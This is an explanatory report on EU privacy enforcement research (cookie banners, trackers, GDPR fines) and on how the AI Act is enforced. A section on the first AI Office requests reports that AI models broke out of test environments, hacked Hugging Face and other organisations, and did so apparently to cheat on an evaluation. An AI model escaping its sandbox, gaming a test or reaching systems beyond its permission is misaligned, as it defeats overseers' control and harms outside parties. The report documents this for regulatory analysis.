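The EU's ePrivacy Directive, a law on electronic communications that predates the GDPR, has required consent for most cookies since 2009. Cookies are small files that sites store on a visitor's device. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) summarizes a four-year study of that rule, which found that 49% of websites placed cookies before visitors had agreed and 28% had no consent mechanism. The share of sites breaking the rule did not change during the study. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2020) explain in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* that maximum fines for privacy breaches were then mostly between €12,000 and €600,000, depending on the country.

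When the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, the maximum fine rose to €20 million or 4% of turnover. Among the popular sites covered by *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage*, the share with a consent banner rose from 38.9% to 61.9% around that date. The value of the European market didn't change overnight, so it can't explain why so many sites had waited nine years. Larger fines may explain it. But the GDPR also defined consent more strictly and got far more publicity than the directive, and either could have prompted site owners to install a banner, which costs little.

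### A drop in trackers and a rebound

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) reports that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for EU visitors in the week after the GDPR took effect. Total vendor use had recovered by the end of 2018, but use of advertising vendors, the category regulators were examining most closely, remained lower.

The company in Seoul might have behaved this way, cutting back when the threat was new and relaxing as months passed with almost no fines. Alternatively, sites may have switched vendors off while they installed consent software and then switched them back on, but that wouldn't explain why advertising was different.

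Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 sites from May 2017 to November 2018. They separated sites aimed at EU audiences from the rest, mainly by country domains such as .de and .fr. Sites aimed at Europeans cut the number of third parties they contacted by 8.1%, and other sites cut it by 2.4%. The number of third parties that set cookies fell by 12.8% on sites aimed at Europeans and by 5.5% on the others. The data came from a project that loads pages from servers in California, so an American visitor would have experienced these changes. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), the published version of the study, stresses that sites not subject to the GDPR also cut back on third parties.

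This spillover was small and mostly brief. Sites with non-EU audiences were contacting as many third parties as before within four months, while sites with EU audiences were on course to take 22 months. The fall in third-party cookies looked more lasting in both groups.

Peukert and colleagues also checked 57 piracy sites, whose hidden owners have little to fear from any regulator. The law should not have affected these sites, and their estimated fall of 2.8% was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. But that estimate was slightly larger than the 2.4% fall for non-EU sites as a whole, so the check doesn't rule out that something else was changing the whole web in 2018.

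Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, lists the difficulty of finding a suitable control group among the main obstacles to studying the GDPR. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, made one of the more careful attempts. They used data from real users' browsers to compare 67 publishers with 227 others from May 2017 to December 2019. The 67 either had an EU country domain or got more traffic from the EU than from elsewhere.

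The average number of trackers rose from 16.6 before the GDPR to 22.8 after it for the EU publishers, and from 9.3 to 19.4 for the others. If the EU publishers had added as many trackers as the others did, they would have reached 26.7. Miller and colleagues therefore credit the GDPR with about four fewer trackers per publisher, or 14.8%.

Their figure assumes that without the GDPR, both groups would have added the same number of trackers. Assuming equal percentage growth instead puts the EU publishers at about 34.7 trackers without the law, and the reduction at 34%. In a broader sample of 29,735 publishers, the reduction was only about one tracker per publisher. The law also partly covered the control group, since about a tenth of its traffic came from EU users. All of these estimates show a reduction, so the GDPR probably did restrain tracking in Europe, but the size of the effect is very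 uncertain. Miller and colleagues also found little effect on advertising trackers, the category where Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found the most lasting effect. That makes it harder to argue that sites held back on the kinds of tracking regulators were scrutinizing.

### The same sites visited from ten countries

*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) tested whether websites treat Europeans differently. In January 2025, identical virtual computers in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Germany, India, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain and California each visited the same 525 globally popular sites. A browser extension recorded connections to known trackers for 60 seconds per site, and nobody clicked on anything. The comparison uses the 420 sites that loaded in all ten places.

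Visitors from the two EU countries, Germany and Spain, encountered an average of 4.8 tracker connections per site, 50.5% fewer than the 9.7 encountered by visitors from the other eight locations. Germany had the fewest (4.2), followed by Spain (5.3), while Australia had 11.2 and California 11.7. About 73% of the sites showed a banner to visitors from Germany and Spain, compared with 37% to 46% elsewhere.

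| Where a site showed a consent banner | Sites | Share of 420 |
|---|---|---|
| In all ten countries | 119 | 28% |
| In no country | 97 | 23% |
| In exactly two countries (Germany and Spain for 68 sites) | 72 | 17% |
| In exactly three countries | 40 | 10% |
| In one country, or in four to nine | 92 | 22% |

Of the 323 sites that showed a banner anywhere, 119 (37%) showed it everywhere and 21% showed it only in Germany and Spain. Yu and colleagues describe the 119 sites as a moderate Brussels effect and the overall pattern as mainly a Brussels shield. The 37% may overstate the EU's influence, because all ten countries generally require some kind of notice, so a site with banners everywhere may be following several countries' laws rather than applying EU rules outside the EU.

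The same banner can also limit tracking less in one place than in another. Yu and colleagues tested this on 36 of the sites. In Germany, ignoring the banner led to 48.5% fewer tracker connections than accepting it, but in California the reduction was only 21.1%. California law allows tracking until users opt out, so many trackers had already loaded before visitors could answer the banner. Counting only banners would therefore overstate how much European practice these sites had brought to California, since most of what they brought was the notice itself.

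In *RegTrack*, Prasad, Vora and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap with different sites and software. They visited 743 popular sites from eight locations and counted the outside domains known for advertising or tracking that each site contacted. Before the visitor clicked anything, a site contacted an average of 9.3 such domains for a visitor in France and 48.5 for one in Ohio. After the visitor clicked "accept all", the averages were 33.9 and 56.2. The French visitor's count was still 40% lower, but much of the gap had closed, and the paper cites research in which 72% of users accepted. The protection therefore mainly helps Europeans who refuse or ignore the banner. Tracking varied much more with the visitor's location than with the country where the site was hosted.

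Treating visitors differently by country appears to take little effort. On 990 of the 4,200 visits that Yu and colleagues compared, the site connected to a geolocation address belonging to OneTrust, which sells ready-made consent banners. Sorting visitors by country seems to be part of software that many sites already use, which supports Frankenreiter's view that telling users apart is easy.

National sites have less reason to treat visitors differently by location. Dimova and colleagues loaded 500 sites with European country domains, first from an EU address and then from an American one. They found 74% of the banners from the EU address and 65% from the American one, so location mattered much less than on the global sites. A Slovenian newspaper has few American readers, so it would earn little by tracking them more. Extending the European rule could affect most of a global site's visitors.

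### Similar laws with less active regulators

Privacy laws in five of the eight non-EU locations also require sites to ask visitors before tracking them. If the wording of the law determined what sites did, visitors there would have much the same experience as visitors in Germany. The grid shows how Yu and colleagues classified the ten locations.

| Consent rule | High enforcement | Medium enforcement | Low enforcement |
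|---|---|---|---|
| Sites must ask before tracking | Germany, Spain | South Korea | Brazil, India, Singapore, South Africa |
| Users can opt out | None | Australia, Canada, California | None |

Brazil is the most useful comparison because its data protection law closely follows the GDPR. Its regulator is still new, and most of its early sanctions concerned data breaches rather than tracking. Global sites showed far fewer banners there than in Germany or Spain, and only ten of them showed banners in exactly those three countries. Popular Brazilian sites made more tracker connections on average than popular sites in Canada, India, Singapore, South Africa or South Korea. Singapore and South Africa have had privacy laws for more than a decade with little enforcement of consent. Enforcement of India's 2023 law had not yet begun, so India offers little evidence of how companies treat a law that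 regulators neglect.

South Korea has a consent rule comparable to the GDPR's, and its regulator has acted against large companies, including Meta in a case worth about $15 million. Only 1.8% of the most popular sites with a Korean domain showed a consent banner, while 75.9% connected to at least one tracker. A few big cases apparently did not lead ordinary Korean sites to ask for consent. But those sites made few tracker connections on average, about as many as popular Spanish sites. They may track less than sites elsewhere, or the list used to recognize trackers may miss Korean advertising companies.

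The main flaw in this evidence is that the two countries with high enforcement are also the only two EU countries. We therefore can't tell from these data whether sites protect Germans because of German regulators, the EU's size, or the longer time sites have had to adapt to European law. Yu and colleagues also made the classification themselves, and their main evidence for the "high" rating is a total of fines for the whole EU. Among the other eight places, neither the consent rule nor the enforcement rating made much difference to how many global sites showed banners.

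*GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*, an article in the trade publication Help Net Security, draws a stronger conclusion than the study can support. Yu and colleagues say they can't determine whether a country's law causes the tracking they observed, only whether the two are correlated.

Prasad and colleagues visited sites from France, Germany and Ireland, which have the same law but different regulators. Banners appeared on 60% to 61% of sites in all three countries. Dimova and colleagues counted 43 cookie cases brought by France, 25 by Germany and four by Ireland. Global sites evidently treat the EU as one block. They may do this because it is one market, or because a site that serves all of Europe has to consider its most aggressive regulator.

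### Reject buttons under different European regulators

Comparing national sites within Europe avoids part of this problem, since the law is broadly the same but the regulators differ. Dimova and colleagues replayed archived copies of 11,364 sites from 30 countries (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), dating from September 2018 to September 2024. They measured compliance by whether each banner had a button to reject tracking. Consent is freely given only if refusing is as easy as accepting, but sites lose advertising income whenever visitors use a reject button.

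In September 2018, 2,479 of the sites had a banner and kept one throughout the period. The number that complied by offering both an accept and a reject button rose from 73 (2.94%) at the start to 760 (30.66%) by the end, so about seven in ten still had no easy way to refuse. The software detected only about half of the banners that a person found by hand, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

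Dimova and colleagues measured what regulators did by counting 287 cookie cases in noyb's public database and noting which authorities had published guidance on banners. Across countries, compliance had a correlation of 0.42 with the number of cases and 0.62 with the existence of guidance. Squaring these figures shows that the number of cases could account for about 18% of the variation in compliance between countries, and the existence of guidance for about 38%.

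| Country | Cookie cases | Guidance published | Sites with a reject button, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 15 | 2020 | 60.6% |
| Spain | 74 | 2019, 2020, 2023 | 43.2% |
| Slovakia | None found | None found | 42.7% |
| France | 43 | 2020 | 42.0% |
| Belgium | 34 | 2023 | 31.0% |
| Poland | 2 | None found | 20.3% |
| Lithuania | None found | None found | 14.1% |

Denmark did best, with no recorded cookie fines. In 2024, reject buttons appeared on an average of 38% of sites in the 12 countries with dated guidance and 24% in the ten without. Guidance alone threatens nobody with a fine, but this gap is only weak evidence against the penalty hypothesis because the test records whether guidance exists, not when it appeared. Austria and Belgium published theirs in 2023, near the end of the period, so it can't explain most of what their sites did before then. Authorities may also write guidance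 where the public and companies already care about privacy.

Slovakia reached the same level as France despite having no known cookie case and no guidance. Dimova and colleagues suggest that enforcement elsewhere spilled over into a country with an inactive regulator. That is possible, but Slovakia's regulator imposes many small fines, and some of them may have been for cookie breaches and never listed in a public database.

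The choice of banner software may explain some of the differences between countries, because some products are more common in particular countries. In 2024, 55% of sites using Cookiebot's banners had a reject button, compared with 49% for OneTrust, 27% for sites with their own banners and 13% for a free tool called Cookies Consent. However, Dimova and colleagues found that compliance rose in similar ways with and without these products, and concluded that site owners, not software suppliers, were responsible for most of the improvement.

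One of the paper's five authors, Vincent Toubiana, works at the CNIL, the French data protection authority. His affiliation matters more for the paper's interpretation than for its counts. Other researchers can check the counts against the public archives, but the paper attributes much of the changes in France to the CNIL's decisions.

### France after the decisions against Google and Meta

On 31 December 2021 the CNIL penalized Google and Meta because their banners offered an "accept" button without a "reject" button beside it. Google's €150 million fine rested on the ePrivacy Directive, not the GDPR, according to *Google's Chrome Antitrust Paradox* (2024). The one-stop shop, which sends most big GDPR cases to Ireland, does not cover that directive, as Privacy International's *CNIL fines Google and Amazon for the unlawful use of cookies* explains in connection with other French fines. The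 CNIL could therefore act by itself against companies whose European headquarters are in Dublin.

By March 2022, 16% more French sites had a reject button, and another 22% had added one by September. On 21 April, Google announced that it would redesign its banner to meet the CNIL's requirements. The CNIL has power only in France, but Google then changed the banner across the EU, and Meta made similar changes outside France.

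The French record also allows a comparison between guidance and penalties. The CNIL had published a recommendation on cookies in 2020 and given companies until March 2021 to follow it. Dimova and colleagues saw no similar increase after the recommendation or after the deadline. French sites mostly did not respond until the regulator penalized two famous companies. Of all the evidence on trackers and banners, this comes closest to what the penalty hypothesis predicts.

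The evidence is still thin. Only 81 French sites had a banner throughout the period, so the 16% increase by March amounts to 13 sites at most. Reject buttons also spread across Europe in 2022, and France followed the general trend more closely than most countries did. Every country may have reacted to the French decisions, which would leave no unaffected group to compare France with, or something else may have caused the general rise, in which case France might have improved anyway. Reject buttons spread even faster between December 2023 and September 2024. Dimova and colleagues could not attribute that increase to a single cause, but they mention European guidelines from October 2023 as one possibility.

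### Letters from noyb

Private groups can also put pressure on sites. In May 2021 noyb wrote to about 500 sites that used OneTrust's banners, threatening to file formal complaints with regulators unless they fixed the banners. Dimova and colleagues report that 42% had done so by August. But noyb then filed 422 complaints, so most of the sites can't have satisfied it. The 42% may refer to faults in the banners, not whole sites.

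Either way, some sites changed within three months, without a fine or even a formal case. Such a letter greatly raises the expected penalty. In the earlier example, the company in Seoul had a 20% chance of detection and a 2% chance overall of a fine that would stand. Once a complainant has documented the breach and promised to tell the regulator, the chance of detection is close to 100%, and the overall chance rises to about 10%. A letter also tells the company exactly what is wrong, so it would also help site owners who broke the law through carelessness rather than calculation.

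The share of OneTrust banners with a reject button rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022, after noyb had sent a second round of complaints. The French decisions came in the same period, so the data can't separate their effect from noyb's. Cookiebot's banners improved most between June 2020 and December 2021, before the French decisions and even though noyb had sent its first letters to OneTrust's customers. So some of the rise at OneTrust would probably have happened without noyb.

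### The 2019 fine on Google

There was an earlier test of how others react to a prominent fine before the French decisions of 2021. On 21 January 2019, the CNIL fined Google €50 million under the GDPR, the most prominent penalty under that law up to then. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* examines what followed at 1,104 websites based outside the EU by comparing each site's visits from EU users with those from other users.

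After the fine, EU visits fell by a further 5.1% relative to the rest. France, which imposed the fine, did not stand out. Its difference was 1.3% toward a smaller fall and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and leaving France out gave a similar fall of 5.4%. This could mean that a well-publicized fine made enforcement more credible throughout Europe, rather than mainly worrying people and companies in France.

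Miller, Skiera and Schmitt are cautious about that reading. EU visits had been falling since May 2018, and their model doesn't allow for different trends before the fine, so the 5.1% may just be the earlier decline continuing. They also found that visits were already falling in countries whose regulators had not yet acted. The number of visits also measures what users did, rather than what sites did. A site might lose visitors because it had cut back on targeted advertising or because people had become more wary of being tracked, and neither would show that it had started to respect the law.

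### The evidence against the four predictions

The market access, penalty and joint hypotheses made different predictions about timing, similar laws, fines on competitors and postponed deadlines. The evidence on trackers and banners is relevant to each of them, but more to some than to others.

| Test | Evidence | Explanation it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Banners spread at the 2018 deadline, but reject buttons spread mainly from 2022 | Penalty, for the costly duty |
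| Similar laws, different regulators | More reject buttons where EU regulators were more active, but global sites treat EU countries alike | Penalty for national sites, unclear for global ones |
| A fine on one company | French sites added reject buttons within months of the 2021 decisions | Penalty, on a small sample |
| A postponed deadline | French sites did not respond noticeably to the grace period or to its end | None |

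Market access alone is the weakest explanation for how websites behaved. Google had a huge European business and a published French rule, but it changed its banner only after a fine. The evidence is less clear outside France because the rule was less clear there. Italy's authority, for example, did not want the first layer of a banner to give refusing the same place as accepting. But in France the duty was clear by 2020, and continued access to the market did not make Google or most other sites meet it.

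The joint hypothesis predicts that the companies with the most to lose in Europe respond first once enforcement is credible. This is harder to judge because none of these studies recorded how much of each site's income came from Europe. Google and Meta fit the prediction, since they changed their banners soon after the fines. But they were also the companies fined, so any explanation that includes penalties would predict that they respond first.

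The French grace period is weak evidence about the effects of postponing a law, because the CNIL was giving companies time to meet an existing duty. Sites that had ignored that duty for years had little reason to take the new deadline seriously.

Correlations like those between cases and reject buttons can't show which came first, or whether public concern about privacy produced both. Researchers would learn more by comparing similar sites under different regulators, such as French-language news sites in France and Belgium, every month before and after the December 2021 decisions. The CNIL's decisions would be the likely cause if only the French sites added reject buttons. If both groups added them at the same speed, either the threat of enforcement also influenced the Belgian sites or something else caused the change.

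There is even less evidence about how enforcement affects users outside Europe. In 2025, after almost seven years of the GDPR and several large fines, Yu and colleagues found that global sites still tracked Californians and Australians more than Germans. A stricter European regulator might have narrowed this gap by making it riskier to run separate versions of a site, or widened it by forcing sites to remove trackers only for Europeans. Repeating the ten-country visits before and after a major European decision would show which happens.

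## Who enforces the AI Act and what they have done so far

The GDPR leaves most of the biggest cases to Ireland's regulator. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, supervises all companies that make general-purpose models, wherever they are headquartered. National authorities supervise most of the other companies the Act covers.

### Who supervises which company

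The AI Omnibus of July 2026, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave the AI Office more of this work. The office is the only supervisor of an AI system if the same company or corporate group made both the system and the model behind it. It therefore supervises ChatGPT, but if a Danish furniture chain builds a customer service bot on the same OpenAI model, the Danish authority supervises the bot. The AI Office is also the only supervisor of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

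National authorities supervise some AI systems even when one company made both the system and its underlying model. These include systems used in critical infrastructure, courts and products such as medical devices. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the AI that the EU's own institutions use.

A national authority that suspects a violation by a company the AI Office supervises has to send the office a reasoned request. The office then has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, explain why. Under the GDPR, other countries' regulators could force Ireland's regulator to take a tougher decision, and they often did. National authorities have no such power over the AI Office. An active office could produce cases faster than the GDPR's one-stop shop, but national regulators can't make up for a passive one.

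### From a letter to a fine

The AI Office's mildest power is to request information. For an AI system such as a chatbot, the office can send either a simple request, which the company may decline to answer, or a formal decision, which it must obey. A misleading answer to either can lead to a fine.

The European Commission can also test a model itself, under rules set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make the model work), and the means to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. Evaluators can get as much access as the company's own employees, or more, and the Commission can make the company switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators did. It can hire outside experts, after checking whether they have worked for any provider in at least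 the previous 12 months. Developers guard their weights closely, so some might find an evaluation more unwelcome than a moderate fine.

After an evaluation, the Commission can request changes to the model or, in serious cases, its restriction, withdrawal or recall. If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, it can order interim measures before it opens a formal case, including keeping a model off the market. This requires only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. A company could therefore lose access to the European market long before it is fined.

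Before fining a company, the Commission opens formal proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The company's outside lawyers can see the evidence. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine, and any step in its investigation interrupts that period, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The Commission closes the case if it finds no grounds for a fine, but can reopen it if the company gave misleading information or the model's risks change significantly.

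The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in order. It can request information, evaluate a model and demand changes without opening formal proceedings, so reports that the EU is "investigating" a company can be accurate even if no formal case exists.

For AI systems, the office can also enter and seal business premises and question staff, but only at sites in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research in California, so written requests and remote access will matter more in their cases. The office must publish its penalty decisions on AI systems and name the companies, so competitors will hear about these fines, unlike many of the small GDPR fines in Slovakia.

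If the office fines a company over an AI system, the company can appeal to the Court of Justice of the EU, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. No Irish court has to confirm the fine first, which removes one reason billions in GDPR fines remain unpaid. But the EU courts can also be slow, as WhatsApp's challenge showed.

### How many people do this work

Shortly before the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. Two days later, a Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures: 38 people in the AI safety team, 34 in regulation and compliance, and 145 in the whole AI Office. The two teams closest to enforcement therefore had about 72 people, not all of whom work on cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an advocacy group, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement.

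Soares reports that the Commission had proposed 38 extra posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget, whereas *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026), an Associated Press report, described them as a team that the EU was already adding. Soares's account fits the Omnibus better, which promises the office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the budget procedure. If all 38 people arrive and join those two teams, the teams will have about 110 people. Pour Demain, a group that campaigns for strong enforcement, recommends at least 160 for supervising models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare.

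Whether 72 people is too few depends on the task. A data protection authority may be responsible for hundreds of thousands of companies, while only a few developers make the most capable models. If the office concentrates on those developers, it will have more staff per company than any GDPR regulator. But it also has to supervise their chatbots and the AI in large platforms, and the companies can outspend it on lawyers and engineers.

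The office has some outside help. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, and the Commission can appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model. The office has also invited bids for technical help with testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. The Commission describes its regulatory thinking on agents as preliminary, although agents caused the incidents behind its first inquiries.

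Finding breaches may be harder than proving them. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of one such incident from a company's blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports his criticism and describes three channels the Commission has opened to get more information. Anyone can complain about a system the AI Office supervises, companies that build on a model can complain about its maker, and people who work with AI companies can report wrongdoing in confidence. The last channel may matter most, because outsiders rarely see how a developer tests its models.

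### National authorities and the banned practices

Only eight member states had a contact point on the Commission's list by the summer, and some of them may not have a working authority, since a government can name a contact point without hiring investigators.

The bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, a year and a half longer than the transparency duties that national authorities also enforce. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that member states compared their experience of prohibited practices and market surveillance at a meeting of the AI Board, their coordinating body, on 18 November 2026. So at least some authorities have started work on the bans. The newsletter's summary of the meeting mentions no case against a company, but this is weak evidence that there are none, because national authorities can investigate, and sometimes fine, without an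 announcement.

Regulators may also prefer to punish the same conduct under an older law. The Act bans scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases, which is close to what Clearview AI does, but every fine on Clearview so far came from a data protection authority. The Commission can also enforce the bans for the systems it supervises (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

### The first requests and the first possible cases

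For a year from August 2025, the AI Office could only ask model providers to cooperate. Many of them had signed its Code of Practice, though Meta had not. An official told Soares in July 2026 that the office planned to continue a "constructive dialogue" even after it gained enforcement powers.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Stan reports that they did it to cheat on the evaluation. At the end of the month, Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organisations during tests. Two days later, on 2 August, the Commission's powers took effect.

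The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in a speech on 9 October that they had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, and included a question about whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

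On the day of the Dublin speech, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen didn't name either company in Dublin. According to Uuk, who cites the news site Rapporteur, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

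On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

| Step | Position in early December 2026 |
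|---|---|
| Request for information | Sent to leading model providers from 24 August, and to OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacks |
| Evaluation with compulsory access to a model | None announced |
| Interim or corrective measures | None announced |
| Formal proceedings that could lead to a fine | None opened, though Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing two |
| Fine | None |

This is not slow by the GDPR's standards. France fined Google €50 million almost eight months after that law took effect, and the equivalent date for the AI Office's powers would be late March 2027. Rivals often never hear about information requests, but the press reported these two, so competitors know that an escape during testing can prompt one. But the only two companies known to face such questions had published accounts of their own incidents. A developer that kept a similar hack quiet might not have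 heard from the office, which gives others a reason to disclose less.

### Whether the Act covers accidents during testing

Constantin cites lawyers who argue that the Act's exemption for research and pre-market testing puts both companies' incidents outside the Commission's authority. But Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

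The second argument is stronger if the company was already selling the model in Europe. The company then had a duty to assess and reduce the model's risks, and the model's behavior in a test is evidence of how well the company did that. The Commission would be punishing a poor assessment and wouldn't need to show that the test itself broke the law. The exemption looks much harder to get around for an unreleased model. According to Stan, one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship at the time, so the case may depend partly on when and where OpenAI released it.

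The companies may also have an argument about timing. Both disclosed their incidents before the Commission gained the power to fine them on 2 August 2026. The obligations already applied to newer models, but a court might have to decide whether a later fine can punish earlier conduct. A failure to correct the problem after 2 August would be easier to pursue.

If the Commission wins, the Act will affect how a company tests models in its California laboratory. A developer can't easily limit that change to Europe, since it usually tests one model for the whole world. If the Commission loses, developers will know that some of their riskiest work is exempt. Companies would probably also think fines less likely, because the office would have lost its first major case.

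### The Digital Omnibus

*EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Virkkunen opposed any delay to the Act and wanted the technical standards and the national authorities ready in time. Two months later the Commission proposed the Omnibus, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

If a maker of hiring software had stopped its compliance work that autumn because it guessed the deadline would move, it would have been right. A competitor that finished on time would have spent the money 16 months earlier than necessary. Companies may remember this when planning for the new December 2027 deadline, and some may wait for another postponement.

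The later date also gives companies more time to sell products that will be exempt. A provider that has lawfully sold a high-risk system before the duties apply can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years, although software that changes often may lose the exemption sooner. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

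The Commission's case for the Omnibus is that simpler rules are easier to apply and enforce. The standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would check compliance. The amending law's preamble argues that keeping the original date would have raised costs unjustifiably. The original date would also have been hard to enforce, because a company accused of poor data quality could have replied that no standard defined good quality, and some countries might have had no authority to bring a case. The Commission's summary of its proposal, in a Council of the EU document, also lists central oversight of many AI systems as a simplification.

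The argument for central oversight is convincing, given the GDPR's record with cross-border cases, but the argument for delay is weaker. Delay rewards governments that missed their own deadline and gives them little reason to meet the next one. The delay helps only if the standards and authorities are ready by December 2027.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, and it gave the AI Office the power to inspect premises, impose daily penalties and make companies' promises binding. It therefore weakened the threat of enforcement for companies that sell hiring or credit software and strengthened it for OpenAI, Google and others that run chatbots on their own models. Among other changes that helped smaller companies, firms slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized now face the lower of the two maximum fines for most breaches, as smaller firms already did.

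### Pressure from the United States

In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Soares reports that President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most leading model developers are American, so almost any large case under the AI Act could lead to a trade dispute.

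There is no public evidence that this pressure has changed a decision under the AI Act. The Commission was willing to anger Washington when it fined Google, and if Bloomberg is right, it is preparing to do so again. The pressure may affect the size or timing of a penalty more than whether the Commission imposes one. It could also lead the Commission to settle for binding commitments, which would change a company's conduct without a fine for Trump to attack.

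Europe's deep dependence on American software companies, which McNeil describes, also makes removing a product from the market a less credible threat than a fine. If the Commission ordered a widely used model off the market, European businesses that had built products on it would suffer within days and complain to their own governments. A developer with many European customers may therefore expect a fine or an order to make changes, even though the law lets the Commission go further.

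Political change in the US may also affect enforcement. Uuk summarizes a Financial Times report that the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement on AI since Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in the November elections. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss AI governance with the new Congress. The change could make a case against an American company less politically risky, or make the Commission reluctant to start one while it is looking for partners in Washington.

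### Calls for full enforcement

In a letter sent just before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups asked von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use them "with confidence and resolve", arguing that the law's credibility depends on penalties. Touzet, whose organisation was behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Six months from 2 August 2026 is early February 2027, so a formal case in December or January would still fall within that period.

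A second open letter came in November from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they want the Commission to follow its information requests with every stronger measure the law allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own claims, such as how much computing power they used or how a model performed in tests, so the EU would need its own way to check these claims.

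The French record on cookie banners supports the signatories' view that penalties matter. But Earnhart and Friesen's study of chemical plants is a reason for caution about small fines, because raising penalties was associated with more pollution where enforcement was weak. The call for independent checks is easier to support. A regulator that accepts companies' own figures will mostly catch the ones that report honestly, and the AI Office already depends on companies to disclose their own accidents. Checking the figures takes evaluators and technical staff, which the AI Office is short of, and how many more it gets will depend on the 2027 budget.

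## What AI companies did before any fine

From 2 August 2025 to 2 August 2026, providers of new general-purpose models had duties that nobody could enforce. The market access hypothesis predicts that they complied from the first day, while the penalty hypothesis predicts that they waited until shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes supervision during that year as very cooperative.

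Many companies signed a voluntary code within weeks, but the largest developers took most of the year to publish a document the law required.

### The code for model providers

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is relevant only to the few developers whose models pose systemic risk. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 signatories on 1 August, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) put the number at 29 in February 2026. By September the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, plus xAI. The Commission gives no reason for the drop. The list still includes the best-known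 developers that signed in 2025, but no major Chinese developer.

Signing the EU code of practice brought advantages that depended on future enforcement. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, and Euronews (2025) reported that companies that stayed out would face more inspections. Companies that signed in August 2025 may therefore have been anticipating enforcement in August 2026, or they may have signed because the promise was easy to make.

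Meta refused to sign the code, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", that the code created legal uncertainty and that some of its measures went far beyond the Act. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, though most of the large ones did. In June 2026 the White House was still urging Meta to join a voluntary American program under which OpenAI, Google and others already submitted their new models for review, according to Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

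xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter. It has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

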